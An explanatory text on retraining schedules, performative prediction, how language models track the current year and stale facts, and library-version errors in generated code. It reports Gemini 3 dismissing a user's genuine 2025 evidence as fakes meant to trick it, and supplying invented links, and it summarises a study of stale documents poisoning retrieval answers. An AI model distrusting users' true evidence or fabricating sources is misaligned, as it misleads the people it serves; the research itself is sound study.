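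The derivative, k/2 − R/T², is zero when T = √(2R/k). With k = $500 and R = $4,000, the best interval is √16 = 4 weeks.

| Interval | Decay per week | Retraining per week | Total per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | $250 | $4,000 | $4,250 |
| 2 weeks | $500 | $2,000 | $2,500 |
| 4 weeks | $1,000 | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| 8 weeks | $2,000 | $500 | $2,500 |

Rough figures for k and R are good enough, because an interval twice or half as long as the best one costs only 25% more. The interval depends on the square root of k, so an estimate of k that is four times too high only halves the interval.

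The formula assumes that decay is steady, that every retrain costs the same and resets the decay to zero, and that the right answers arrive in time to train on. A constant delay raises the weekly cost but doesn't change the best interval. If each new model is already a week old when it goes live, the weekly cost rises by k, or $500, and the best interval is still four weeks. The assumption of steady decay is the weakest, since a new bridge adds most of its cost in one day.

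When it is uncertain whether a shift has happened, *Retraining as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (Katz, 2026) proposes retraining if the probability of a shift exceeds the cost of an unnecessary retrain divided by the cost of leaving a shifted model in place. If a retrain costs $1,000 and a stale model would lose $500 a day for ten days, the threshold is 1,000/5,000 = 20%. This is far below the 95% confidence that many statistical tests require, because a missed shift here costs five times as much as a false alarm. Katz wants such rules to replace calendar schedules. However, they need a believable probability of a shift, and Katz accepts that some organisations can't estimate the costs.

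### Schedules, alarms and continual updates

The strongest recent support for retraining on a fixed schedule comes from *When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026), which compares policies across 3,933 simulated runs. Each artificial stream had 10,000 cases and changed halfway through, and each policy could retrain at most 5, 10 or 20 times. One policy spaced its retrains evenly, another retrained when the recent error rate passed a threshold, and another retrained when ADWIN, the adaptive-window detector, raised an alarm. The table gives accuracy after the change for models that stayed frozen between retrains.

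| Policy | Sudden change | Gradual change | Alternating change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | 70.3% | 71.2% | 56.0% |
| Error threshold | 61.8% | 61.4% | 60.1% |
| ADWIN alarm | 61.4% | 55.2% | 57.8% |
| Never retrain | 48.9% | 50.1% | 52.5% |

The two alarm policies failed for opposite reasons. When new models took little time to deploy, the error threshold triggered about 12 retrains before the sudden change, all in response to random variation, leaving none for afterwards. ADWIN missed most gradual changes and used only 30% of its retrains on them. The alarms did better when the world kept switching between two states, but the difference could be due to chance.

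The design somewhat favours the schedule. It sets a hard cap on retrains and puts the change exactly halfway, so a schedule always has about half its retrains left when the change comes. A real company that had wasted its budget on false alarms could usually find money for one more retrain. But the warning about false alarms still holds, because the thresholds came from a calibration meant to prevent them. Dasari also found that a schedule skips every other retrain if it calls for one every 500 steps but training and deployment take 520.

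Continual updating nearly eliminated the differences between the retraining policies. When the model adjusted its weights slightly after every case, accuracy on the artificial data was about 77% under every policy, including the one that never retrained. But this was a simple linear model that was given the right answer immediately after each case, and a lender that has to wait a year for the right answers could not update this way.

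Continual updating can also make a model forget what it learned earlier. Suppose the delivery model moves its estimate for the Al Asayel route 10% of the way towards each new trip time. After 22 trips over the bridge, the estimate has fallen from 20 minutes to about 6.5. If repairs then close the bridge for a weekend, 22 slow trips will erase most of that change, and the estimate will be too high when the bridge reopens on Monday. Updating more slowly would reduce this forgetting, but the model would take longer to learn about real changes. Teams can mix a sample of older records into each update and keep an earlier version of the model to return to. More elaborate methods have had limited success. *Drift Happens* notes that continual-learning methods did not substantially close the accuracy gap on later research papers in the *Wild-Time* benchmark.

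Two other comparisons favour retraining when an alarm signals drift. In *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models*, Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues (2026) used four kinds of model to sort malware into families. Without retraining, the best kind averaged 84.2% accuracy. With retraining at every period, all four averaged between 93.3% and 96.7%. Retraining only when the inputs had changed came close to those figures with far fewer retrains. The researchers say their tuning gives an upper bound on performance and is not a realistic procedure.

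In a study of 1.35 million loans, Rahman and Tabassum trained a model on loans issued before 2010 and followed it each year from 2010 to 2018. They assigned a cost of five units to each retraining and one unit to each recalibration, which adjusts the predicted probabilities without changing how the model ranks borrowers. They defined volatility as the average year-to-year change in AUC and calibration error combined.

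| Policy | Mean AUC | Mean calibration error | Volatility | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0.608 | 0.035 | 0.032 | 0 |
| Recalibrate every year | 0.608 | 0.026 | 0.042 | 9 |
| Retrain every year on the last three years | 0.661 | 0.025 | 0.031 | 45 |
| Respond to detected changes | 0.641 | 0.032 | 0.029 | 12 |

The selective policy achieved 62% of the improvement in AUC that yearly retraining brought, but only about 30% of the improvement in calibration. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much a lender loses through worse ranking, which the study doesn't estimate. The paper presents the low volatility as an advantage, but its uncertainty ranges for the policies overlap heavily, as expected with nine data points. The reported cost of 12 units is also unclear, because the one retrain and two recalibrations the paper lists should cost seven. The total reaches 12 only if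 the initial training counts as well.

More seriously, the study tests no schedule between "every year" and "never". Retraining every three years would have cost about 15 units, so the saving may come from retraining less often rather than from choosing the right moment.

Zanotti (2025), in *On the retraining frequency of global forecasting models*, tested ten models on retail sales data. One dataset had about 28,000 daily sales histories from Walmart, each for one product in one store, and the other had about 15,000 weekly histories, mostly from online sellers. Each model learned from all the histories in a dataset together. Retraining less often lowered computing costs and kept forecasts about as accurate. *Analyzing the retraining frequency of global forecasting models* (2025) reports that it can cut those costs by up to 75% and that it made forecasts more stable.

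Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, take the cost of retraining into account from the start. Their method uses a handful of past models to forecast how accurate the current model and its possible replacements will be, and retrains if doing so lowers the expected total cost. They express the cost of retraining once, α, as a fraction of the cost of getting every prediction in one period wrong. The table below shows the results on Australian electricity prices. The method in the last row had perfect knowledge of the future.

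| Method | Retrains at α = 0.1 | Total cost | Retrains at α = 0.9 | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADWIN alarm | 1.0 | 2.47 | 1.0 | 3.27 |
| Forecasting method | 2.5 | 2.24 | 0.1 | 2.69 |
| Perfect foresight | 5.6 | 1.93 | 0.0 | 2.68 |

ADWIN retrained equally often at both retraining costs, because its alarms don't depend on cost. The forecasting method had the lowest cost on six of the seven datasets, and an earlier cost-aware method did slightly better on the other, flight delays. Regol and colleagues also prove that over T periods the best plan never has more than T − √(α/L) retrains, where L is the largest difference in error between one period's model and the next. With eight periods, α = 0.9 and L = 0.01, the square root is about 9.5, which makes the limit negative, so the team should not retrain.

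In the malware and loan studies, researchers used hindsight to choose the thresholds for the alarm policies that performed well. A team setting thresholds in advance should expect results closer to Dasari's. A sensible default is therefore to retrain on a schedule based on the interval formula, with an extra retrain after a large change that someone has confirmed with recent answers. Dasari names this combination as future work, so whether it beats a plain schedule is still untested.

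### When the model changes its own data

Retraining can also be a response to changes the model itself caused. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call predictions performative when they influence the outcome they predict. Their example is a bank that charges a higher interest rate to applicants with a higher predicted risk of default, which makes those applicants more likely to default.

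Suppose that 5% of a group of borrowers would default at the bank's lowest interest rate, and that every percentage point of predicted risk adds half a point to the actual default rate. A model that predicts 5% leads to defaults of 7.5%. After retraining on those loans, it predicts 7.5%, which leads to 8.75%. The next round leads to about 9.4%, and the sequence approaches 10%. At 10%, the prediction matches the outcome, and retraining returns the same model. Perdomo and colleagues call this performative stability.

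"Performative Prediction" proves that repeated retraining settles on a single stable model if ε < γ/β, where ε measures how strongly the data responds to changes in the model's weights, γ is the minimum curvature of the loss, and β limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change. Each retrain multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. In the bank example, with squared error as the loss, γ and β are equal and ε is one half, so each retrain halves the remaining distance to the stable value of 10%.

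If the data react more strongly to the model's predictions, retraining may never settle on a stable model. Suppose a navigation app's forecast affects how many drivers choose a road, so that the travel time is 40 minutes minus the forecast. A forecast of 10 minutes attracts enough traffic to make the trip take 30. The retrained model predicts 30, drivers stay away, and the trip takes 10. The forecasts alternate between 10 and 30 forever, although a forecast of 20 would be correct.

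Retraining in smaller steps can help. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes a version that limits how far the model moves each time. If the app moved its forecast only halfway from 10 to 30, it would reach 20 in one step. Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues (2024) show in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* that training on data collected under several earlier models can also help. In this example, averaging the trips made under both forecasts also gives 20. A short window of data can therefore be the wrong choice when the model is causing the change, although it is the right choice when roads slow down by themselves.

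A stable model is not necessarily a good one. In the bank example, the stable forecast of 10% has an average squared error of 0.09. A forecast of 0% would lead to lower interest rates, which prevent half of the defaults. It would be wrong about the 5% who still default, but its average squared error would be only 0.05. Retraining would never lead to this forecast, because it only fits the defaults that the last model produced. Perdomo and colleagues show that stable and optimal models are close when sensitivity is low and the loss is sufficiently curved. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) points out that they can be far apart in other cases, and proposes methods that look for the optimal model directly.

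The theory also assumes that a given model always produces the same data, so it doesn't account for outside changes such as a new bridge or a new disease. In some problems, no stable model exists. If early treatment prevented every case of sepsis, a hospital's model retrained on the results would learn that the patients it had flagged were safe. The next version would stop flagging such patients, they would go untreated and fall ill, and the version after that would flag them again. Perdomo and colleagues give a similar abstract example, in which retraining alternates between predicting 1 and 0. The hospital can escape the cycle only by changing what the model predicts, from whether a patient will develop sepsis to whether the patient would develop it without early treatment. Training that model requires records of who received treatment, including some comparable patients who did not.

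## Checking and updating what a language model treats as current

Most people who use a language model can't retrain it. They can only change its input, by adding a date, a search result or a document. Whether this helps depends on what is out of date, and the year is the easiest thing to check.

### Testing the year in two ways

A language model has no clock, so if the software around it doesn't supply the date, any year it gives comes from patterns in its training data. Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues at Stanford University measured these patterns with two tests in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026).

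In one test based on verb tense, researchers gave a model the start of a sentence, such as "In 1960 there", and compared the probabilities of possible next words. They counted "was" and "were" as past forms, and "is", "are" and "will" as present or future forms. The model's tense-based year is the first year for which the present and future forms are more probable than the past ones. If the training data end in 2023, for example, the model should continue the 1960 sentence with "was" and a 2040 sentence with "will", and the switch should come around 2023.

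The other test prompts the model directly for the current year, in ten different wordings, and averages the answers. One prompt is a request for a story about the current year that begins by naming it.

Models acquire these two years at different stages of training. Pretraining on a large body of text produces a base model, which can only continue a text. Developers then fine-tune it on examples of requests and good responses. The tense-based year is already present in the base model. Across 13 base models, it differed from the end of the training data by 0.85 years on average, compared with 2.71 years for an earlier method based on how well a model predicts text from different dates. The tense test is therefore useful for estimating training cutoffs that developers haven't published.

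The stated year comes from fine-tuning. The base version of OLMo2-1B, an open model with about a billion weights, gave years that averaged 2011, with a standard deviation of 15 years, although its training data ran to 2023. After fine-tuning, the model answered 2023 to all ten wordings of the question. When the researchers added 200 to the years in the fine-tuning examples, it answered 2223.

A prompt also easily changes the year a model states. The researchers began the model's input with the line "The current year is", followed by a year, for every year from 1900 to 2250. A version of OLMo2-1B fine-tuned on examples with such a line stated the year in the prompt in 94.6% of these 351 tests, and a version without that training did so in 50.7%. But the tense-based year matched the prompt in only 1.7% and 1.4% of the tests, respectively. With 2041 in its prompt, the model gives the year as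 2041 but still continues "In 2035 there" in the present or future tense.

This is probably because the two tasks draw on different training. To answer the direct question, the model only has to copy a number from its prompt, which fine-tuning teaches it to do. The tense depends on the year inside the sentence, and pretraining included so many sentences linking years to tenses that one line in a prompt has little effect. Experiments on the model's internal state support this explanation. In a larger OLMo2 model, the researchers replaced one component of the state at the year in a sentence with the same component from a sentence about another year, and the tense changed to suit the other year. For the direct question, they found no component that mattered consistently across different wordings.

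The 1.7% sounds worse than it is for everyday use. In these tests the tense-based year always stayed between 2019 and 2030, so only 12 of the 351 target years could have matched, and six of them did. A deployed model usually needs to adjust by only a year or two. Some larger models also did better. The tense-based year matched 53.3% of the targets with Qwen3.5-27B, but less than 40% with every other model. With Qwen3.5-9B it matched only 1.1%, even though that model stated the year correctly every time. Van Adrichem and colleagues didn't measure whether a wrong tense-based year leads to wrong answers on other subjects.

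### Gemini 3 and the year 2025

On 17 November 2025, a day before Google released Gemini 3, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried the model and couldn't get it to accept that it was 2025. According to BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued*, the model's pretraining data ended in 2024. Karpathy showed it news articles, images and search results from 2025. It replied that he was trying to trick it, and listed supposed signs that the images were AI-generated fakes. He then noticed that he had left its Google Search tool off. With the tool on, the model retrieved the current headlines and wrote in its next reply that its "internal clock was wrong".

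Karpathy had put correct evidence into the conversation, but Gemini 3 treated it as fake. The missing search tool, cited as the cause in Storyboard18's *Google's Gemini 3 fell into 'temporal shock'* (2025), therefore can't fully explain the confusion. In text written before 2025, a document dated November 2025 is nearly always fiction or a forecast, so a model trained on such text has good statistical reason to read it that way. A blog post from the same month, *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, describes the same problem in ordinary editing work. Its author gave Gemini 3 a non-fiction newsletter about recent events, and the summary of the model's reasoning called the text a "purely fictional scenario".

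Researchers at Google DeepMind later looked for the source of this behaviour in Gemini's training. They fine-tuned the pretrained version of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from another developer's open dataset, varying only the responses, and tested the resulting models with 800 requests to summarise documents dated 2026. Fine-tuning on responses written by Gemini 3.1 Pro produced the date confusion, while fine-tuning on the dataset's original responses did not, so the responses must have been the main cause.

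The team then tried to find which responses caused the confusion. Prompts that mention dates made up only about 5% to 10% of the set, but swapping the responses to these prompts alone was enough to create or remove the confusion. Deleting the prompts had almost no effect, apparently because milder versions of the same behaviour were spread through the remaining responses. A developer who wants to fix the problem this way therefore has to add examples of the right behaviour, not just remove the bad ones.

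Similar errors continued into 2026. Futurism reported that Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above search results, had given the current year as 2025 "as of early 2026". On Google's developer forum, a user wrote in *Can't get AI studio to think today is NOT the future :-)* that Gemini had mistaken the 2026 dates in a log for a bug and tried to correct them. In *Gemini Pro in Antigravity thinks 2026 is in the future*, another user was converting a website with Gemini inside a coding tool when the model offered to add references. The links it supplied were invented and led to error pages, while the Gemini website gave the same user current links. Individual complaints like these can't show how common the errors are.

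A small test of newer products suggests that outdated facts remain a problem even when search is available. In September 2026, Tom's Guide asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude five questions about recent events and products for its article *Think your AI chatbot is up to date?* ChatGPT got all five right, Gemini got one wrong, and Claude got three wrong with search enabled, including naming the iPhone 17 as Apple's newest. Five questions are far too few to rank the products, and the article identifies the Claude model as version 4.6, which was no longer the latest. None of the questions asked for the date, and the newest Gemini model in Google DeepMind's experiments was 3.1 Pro, so it is unclear whether its successors still treat the present as fiction.

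### Missing facts and dispreferred facts

A model that states the right date can still give outdated facts. Asked in December 2026 who runs a company, it may name someone who left in 2023. One possible reason is that the newer fact is missing, because the model never saw it in training. Another is that the model saw both names and gives the older one a higher probability. Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, call such a newer fact "dispreferred". Their definition has two conditions:

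- P(old answer | question) > P(new answer | question)
- P(new answer | question with a date) is much greater than P(old answer | question with a date)

The date must fall in the period when the newer answer was correct. A model can easily come to favor an outdated answer. If a chief executive served for ten years and the successor took over six months before the training cutoff, the former executive's name probably appears in far more of the training text. Hossain and colleagues consider this imbalance a likely cause but tested it only indirectly.

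The researchers took 8,746 changes of officeholder between 2010 and 2024 from Wikidata, a public database of facts. The positions included heads of state and government, chief executives, chairpersons and head coaches. For each change, they compared the probabilities that each of four open base models, with 1.5 to 8 billion weights, gave to the names of the old and new officeholders.

All four models preferred the older name in 53% to 54% of cases. To count a case as a dispreferred fact, the researchers also required the newer name to reach a minimum probability when the question contained a date, as a check that the model held the newer fact. Only 101 cases met every condition in the smallest model, and 596 in Llama-3.1-8B, the best of the four. These were between about 2% and 13% of the cases in which the models preferred the older name. In the rest, the newer fact was missing or its probability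 was too low.

For the cases that did pass, putting a date in front of the question made the newer name more probable 61% to 81% of the time. Instructing the model to give the current, most up-to-date fact doesn't specify a period as a date does, and it worked only 15% to 42% of the time.

These rates would probably be lower in ordinary use. The researchers had selected cases in which a date in the question changed the answer, so a slightly different wording with a date would usually be expected to change it too. They also chose dates when the newer person was in office, whereas a user would normally give today's date, which may be years after the model's cutoff. When the models wrote freely instead of choosing between two names, none of the methods reliably produced the newer name. Base models often continued the question with a definition or something else that wasn't a name.

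The study nevertheless shows that the newer facts were in the weights. The researchers copied a model's internal state at one layer from the dated question into the undated one, and at the best layer the answer flipped in 72% to 85% of cases. The dated question didn't contain the newer name, so the name could only have come from the model. The dispreferred facts differ between models. Of 1,287 changes that met the definition in at least one model, only six met it in all four, so a list of problem facts made for one model would be of little use for another.

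### Detecting facts that have changed

It would help if software could tell which answers need a date or a search. Researchers have tried to do this with probes, which are small classifiers that take a model's internal state as input and predict something about the question or answer. They measure a probe's performance by its AUROC (the same measure as the AUC used earlier). Here, that is the chance that the probe scores a question with the problem it is meant to detect higher than one without it, so random guessing gives 0.5.

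Hossain and colleagues trained a probe to find dispreferred facts, and its AUROC was between 0.47 and 0.66, close to guessing. At the most permissive threshold they tried, it detected 3% to 23% of the true cases. *The Geometry of Forgetting* (Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.95 for a probe that detects facts that have changed since a model's training. The results don't conflict, because the probes are meant to detect different things.

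| | Hossain and colleagues | Elbadry and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What the probe should find | The model holds the newer answer but prefers the older one | The right answer changed after the model's cutoff |
| What decides whether a case counts | The probabilities the model gives to two names | The date of the change and the model's cutoff |
| Models | Four base models, 1.5 to 8 billion weights | Six fine-tuned models, 2 to 9 billion weights |
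| AUROC | 0.47–0.66 | 0.83–0.95 |

Suppose a country changed its prime minister in 2021 and a model's training data end in 2023. If the model still ranks the earlier name above the new one, Hossain and colleagues may count this as a case of outdated knowledge, but Elbadry and colleagues would not, because the change came before the cutoff.

Their higher score is itself puzzling, because a model's weights are fixed before the change happens and so can't contain a record of it. But they can contain information about how likely a change was. Football clubs replace coaches often, companies rarely change owners, and many political offices have fixed terms. A successor may also have been announced before the cutoff.

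A detector can perform well using such information alone. For example, if half of clubs change coach each year and 5% of companies change owner, the chance that an answer has changed one, two and three years after a model's cutoff is 50%, 75% and 87.5% for coaches, and 5%, about 10% and about 14% for owners. On a test with equal numbers of coach and owner questions at each of these times, a detector that ranked the questions by these chances would have an AUROC of 0.87, with no information about what had happened since the cutoff.

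These rates are invented, but the four kinds of position in the real dataset (heads of government, head coaches, chairs and owners) also change hands at different speeds. A probe could do well just by detecting the year, because a question about 2025 is more likely to have a changed answer than one about 2015. To limit this shortcut, Elbadry and colleagues tested only questions about years after the cutoff, which lowered the AUROC by 0.07 on average. But those years still differ in how likely an answer is to have changed, and the researchers didn't compare the probe with a simple forecast from the year and the type of position.

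They conclude that the probe picks up competition between the known holders of a position, rather than the fact that an answer is out of date. When they strengthened a related signal inside the models, the outdated name became less likely, but the probabilities of other holders changed as well. Their explanation fits the idea of a forecast, since a position with many known holders changes hands often.

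The best evidence that the probe detects something more is a comparison between models. Elbadry and colleagues took changes that happened after one model's cutoff but before another's, and gave both models the same questions. The older model's probe gave the higher score 97.5% to 99.8% of the time. They argue that this rules out any explanation based on the question alone. But each model had its own probe, trained on labels calculated from that model's cutoff. More time also separates each question from the older model's cutoff, so a forecast based on elapsed time would give that model the higher score too. Some comparisons used as many as 985 questions, more than the 700 or so in the held-out fifth of the data, so they seem to include facts the probes were trained on.

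A good forecast would still be useful, because software could use it to determine when to run a search. The models' confidence could not replace such a forecast, since methods based on uncertainty or on ordinary signs of correctness had average AUROCs of 0.49 to 0.57, where 0.5 is chance. About 31% of the answers that named someone who had left before the cutoff had higher confidence than the median correct answer. Both studies used small open models released no later than 2024, so neither shows what a probe would find in a current leading model.

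### What each remedy can do

Missing facts have to come from outside the model or from further training, while a dispreferred fact may need only a better question.

| Remedy | What it can correct | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Stating the date | The stated year, and some dispreferred facts | It can't supply a missing fact |
| Web search | Recent public facts | The search has to run, and the model has to use the results |
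| Retrieval from a stored collection | Private or specialised facts | The collection may be out of date |
| Editing the weights | A few facts known to be wrong | Related answers may stay the same |
| Further training on newer text | Many facts at once | Cost, forgetting and a new cutoff |

Stating the date takes only a few words, so there is little reason to leave it out. But a model doesn't strictly filter what it has learned by that date. Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, tested the reverse case, in which a prompt tells a model to answer as if it knew nothing after a certain date. This worked 65% to 81% of the time on factual questions that the models could otherwise answer, and 39% to 62% of the time on questions where a later event affected the answer only indirectly.

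Asking a model to reason step by step could lower its success rate. GPT-4o's rate on the indirect questions fell from 50.5% to 25.1%, perhaps because the reasoning brought up later events. Having the model first restate the date limit, then recall relevant facts with their years, raised the rate to 66.4%. Knowledge of later events can also leak into tests of forecasting methods on past events. A prompt can't remove that knowledge, so these tests still need a model whose training actually ended before the events.

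Web search can supply facts missing from a model's weights, as it did for Gemini 3, but only if someone or something decides to search. A model that gives an outdated answer with high confidence may never do so. The Claude model in the Tom's Guide check had search available and still named last year's phone. Search results can also be out of date, especially when they come from a stored collection that nobody has updated.

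### When an outdated document overrides a right answer

Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, studied cases in which retrieval makes a good answer worse. They collected 317 questions whose official answer had changed: 87 in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in the policies of online platforms. One of their examples is the *Chevron* doctrine, under which American courts deferred to federal agencies for four decades until the Supreme Court overruled it in 2024. A document that explained the doctrine accurately in 2020 may be wrong about the law today.

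For each question, the researchers prepared one short document that supported the current answer and another in the same format that supported the old one. They first asked the question without any document. If the model answered correctly, they asked again with the outdated document in its input, and called the new answer poisoned if it was no longer correct. This design leaves out questions the model would have got wrong anyway.

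The prompt had a large effect. In one experiment on medical questions, the researchers gave the model either the document alone, under a plain heading with its year, or the document with an instruction to follow it wherever it conflicted with the model's prior knowledge.

| Model | Poisoned by the document alone | Poisoned with the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30% | 66% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37% | 75% |

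The left column better measures the models' own tendency to defer to documents, because in the right column a model that repeats the old answer is following its instructions. Developers do write such instructions, though, because they want their software to use the company's documents instead of the model's memory.

With the instruction, poisoning across four open models of up to 72 billion weights ranged from 66% to 91% in medicine, 20% to 62% in law, 41% to 54% in platform policy and 17% to 35% in software. Larger models did no better overall. GPT-5.5, a stronger model, answered 83 of the medical questions correctly on its own, but an outdated document overturned 74 of those answers.

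The same tendency to follow documents makes retrieval valuable. Without documents, Qwen2.5-7B answered 51 of the 87 medical questions correctly. With the current documents, it answered 86 correctly. With the outdated ones, it kept only 12 of its original 51 correct answers. The experiment gave the model a single document at a time, so it doesn't show what happens when a search returns both versions together.

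Ahmed and colleagues tested whether a date on a document is enough to keep a model from treating outdated guidance as current. They took 50 changes in guidance for which official sources made clear when the old guidance had stopped applying. They showed a model the same old document twice, changing only the date on which the question was supposedly asked. The old guidance was still valid on the earlier date but not on the later one, so the correct answer was the old one the first time and the new one the second time.

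| Model | Switched with dates alone | Switched when told in a sentence when the guidance expired |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 6 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 7 of 50 | 47 of 50 |

When a small table gave the expiry date, both models switched in all 50 cases. Models with 7 or 8 billion weights improved much less. The comparison with publication dates is a little unfair, because a publication date helps only a model that also knows when the guidance changed, and a model whose training ended before the change has no way to know. With the expiry date stated, a model only has to check which of two dates comes first. But software that retrieves documents often has only a publication date, with nothing to show whether the document still applies.

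Asking a model to judge whether its documents were current didn't solve the problem. In another test on the medical questions, Llama-3.1-8B labelled every outdated document as superseded, but also 39 of the 87 current ones. In some cases, a model recognised that a document might be out of date and followed it anyway.

It is better to keep outdated documents out of the input. Ahmed and colleagues tested ranking documents by recency as well as relevance, on sets of one current and two outdated documents. With accurate dates, this reduced poisoning by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points. Without dates it helped very little, and wrong dates could push an outdated document to the top. Even a correct date can mislead, since an old law may still be in force and last month's guidance may already have been withdrawn. A company that maintains its own collection can avoid many of these problems by recording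 when each document stops applying and which document replaces it.

### Changing the weights

Developers with access to a model's weights can try to correct the model itself through weight editing, which changes a small part of the network so that it answers a particular kind of question differently. Van Adrichem and colleagues used two established editing methods on versions of OLMo2-1B, with eight target years from 1988 to 2223. An edit aimed at the stated year made it match all eight targets exactly but left the tense-based year between 2020 and 2023. An edit aimed at verb tense brought the tense-based year within six years of every target, but the stated year stayed at 2022 or 2023.

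The study edited only the year, so it doesn't show how well edits work for company directors or laws. It does show that an edit can pass a test of the answer it targets but leave a closely related answer unchanged. Anyone editing a model also has to know which facts are wrong, and these are hard to list because automatic detection has had weak results.

Further training can change much more at once, but the kind of training matters. When van Adrichem and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples with altered years, the current year implied by the model's use of tense matched the target in only one of eight models. With a target of 2041, it came close at 2040, but with targets of 1988, 2005 and 2008, it stayed at 2020. They had only changed the numbers in old text, so the results are weak evidence of what training on newer text would do.

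OLMo2's original pretraining is a better comparison. It had two stages, and the researchers' counts of years and verb tenses in the data implied a later current year for the second stage than for the first. The year implied by verb tenses rose from 2021 to 2023 for the smaller model and from 2022 to 2024 for the larger one. This fits the earlier finding in *Temporal Generalization* that a model adapted to recent text predicts new text better than one trained only on older text.

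Training on newer text is the most complete remedy, as it can add missing facts and strengthen recent ones that the model ranks behind older ones. It is also expensive, and it can weaken older knowledge that is still correct. The new version begins to go out of date as soon as its data collection ends. Developers should also check whether an older model wrote the responses they use for fine-tuning, because Google DeepMind's experiments suggest that such responses can pass the older model's confusion about dates on to the new one.

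### Checks for a time-sensitive answer

For a single answer that may have changed, a user can go through these checks in order.

1. Consider whether the answer could have changed since the model's cutoff. Officeholders, prices, laws, medical guidance and product ranges often do. For code, the installed version of a library matters more than the date.

2. Put today's date in the prompt. It costs nothing and may bring out a newer fact. A model that repeats the date correctly can still give outdated facts.

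3. Make sure that a search took place. Open the sources the answer cites, check that they exist, and see whether they support it.

4. Find out whether each source still applies. Look for a later version, a repeal or a notice of withdrawal, since a publication date doesn't settle this.

5. Tell the model what you found. "This guidance applied until March 2025" is much more useful to it than the date at the top of the document. Remove any instruction to follow the documents regardless of what else it knows.

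6. If no source is available, ask about specific past dates, such as who held the post in 2022, 2023 and 2024. If the answers differ, the undated answer may be the older one. If they agree, the newer fact could still be missing, so treat the answer as true only up to the model's cutoff.

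## Code written for the wrong version of a library

Language models also write code that works with an earlier or later version of a library but not with the one a project uses. A library is a collection of ready-made code for other programs, and its application programming interface (API) is the set of functions and other parts they can use. NumPy, for example, is a Python library for working with arrays of numbers. Its `reshape` function rearranges an array, so it can turn a row of six numbers into a grid of two rows and three columns.

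NumPy's `reshape` function used to take an argument called `newshape`, so a programmer could write `np.reshape(a, newshape=(2, 3))`. In version 2.1, the developers introduced the name `shape` and deprecated `newshape`, so the old name still worked but they advised against using it. The release notes for version 2.4 list the removal of `newshape`.

| Call | Before 2.1 | 2.1 to 2.3 | 2.4 and later |
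|---|---|---|---|
| `np.reshape(a, newshape=(2, 3))` | Works | Works, with a warning | Fails |
| `np.reshape(a, shape=(2, 3))` | Fails | Works | Works |
| `np.reshape(a, (2, 3))` | Works | Works | Works |

A call that fails stops the program with a `TypeError` about an unexpected argument. The last call works in every version because it passes the shape by position, not by name. The deprecation warning is easy to miss because Python hides it by default unless the call is in the main script.

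Many projects avoid such surprises by pinning their libraries to specific versions. A line such as `numpy==1.26.4` in `requirements.txt` makes the installer fetch exactly that version, even if newer ones exist.

### How far the statistical account applies

If x is a request for code and y is code that works, the removal of `newshape` resembles concept shift because it changed the right y for some requests. Adding new modules (named groups of functions) is more like covariate shift, because programmers start making requests that don't appear in older code. Reweighting old code can't help with those requests, just as reweighting old trips couldn't prepare the delivery model for an open bridge.

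The version number, v, can also be an input:

P(y|x) = Σ P(v|x) P(y|x, v), summed over all versions.

A released version stays as it is, so P(y|x, v) doesn't change. For example, NumPy 1.26 will always accept `newshape`, and 2.4 never will. Only P(v|x) changes, as projects move to newer versions. So a model that had learned the right code for each version would need only the version number to choose between the old call and the new one.

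Changes are easier to detect in software than in roads or diseases. They come in numbered releases, and developers usually describe them, so finding out when `newshape` was removed doesn't require a statistical test. A coding agent can also read the installed library, or run a call and see within seconds whether it fails.

The records are not always reliable, though. Under a convention called semantic versioning, a release may break existing calls only if the first part of its version number increases. *Breaking Changes in Software Ecosystems* (2026), a review of earlier research, notes that not all developers follow the convention, and that information overload leads developers to ignore announcements of changes. NumPy removed `newshape` between versions 2.3 and 2.4, without changing the first number. More removals followed in version 2.5, released on 21 June (NumPy, 2026).

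After a change, a call can also still run but return a different result. *Who Broke Me?* (2026) describes a chat program for choosing coffee shops that upgraded lodash, a JavaScript library, from version 3.10.1 to 4.17.21. In the old version, calling `_.sample()` with a count of 3 returned three random items, but the new version ignores the count and returns one. As a result, the program ended up with an empty list of coffee shops and failed six tests. The error messages named only the test file, not lodash.

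The biggest difference from the earlier examples is that several versions are right at the same time. The Al Asayel bridge opened for every driver at once, but some projects use NumPy 1.26 while others use 2.4. A model that knew only the newest API would write `shape=` for both, and its code would fail in the older projects. Retraining on recent code therefore doesn't fully solve the problem. *LibEvoBench* (Cipollone, Titov et al., 2026) examined about 70,000 `requirements.txt` files from public projects and found that many pinned versions were several years old.

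### Measuring what models know about versions

LibEvoBench tests this knowledge on 29 versions of three Python libraries: ten of NumPy, ten of PyTorch (for building neural networks) and nine of SciPy (for scientific calculations). For each version, the researchers recorded which public functions existed and which arguments they accepted. They used these records to generate about 124,000 questions for three tasks:

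- API calling: the model fills in a missing call in real code from a public project.
- API identification: the model names a function from a description such as "Compute the inverse fast Hankel transform".
- Signature recall: the model lists a function's arguments, given its name and the library version.

An API counts as stable if its signature was the same in every version covered, and as evolving if its signature changed or the API appeared or disappeared. A program classifies each answer by looking it up in the records. Suppose the project uses NumPy 2.4 and the right answer is `np.trapezoid`, which estimates the area under a curve.

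| Outcome | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The intended function | `np.trapezoid` |
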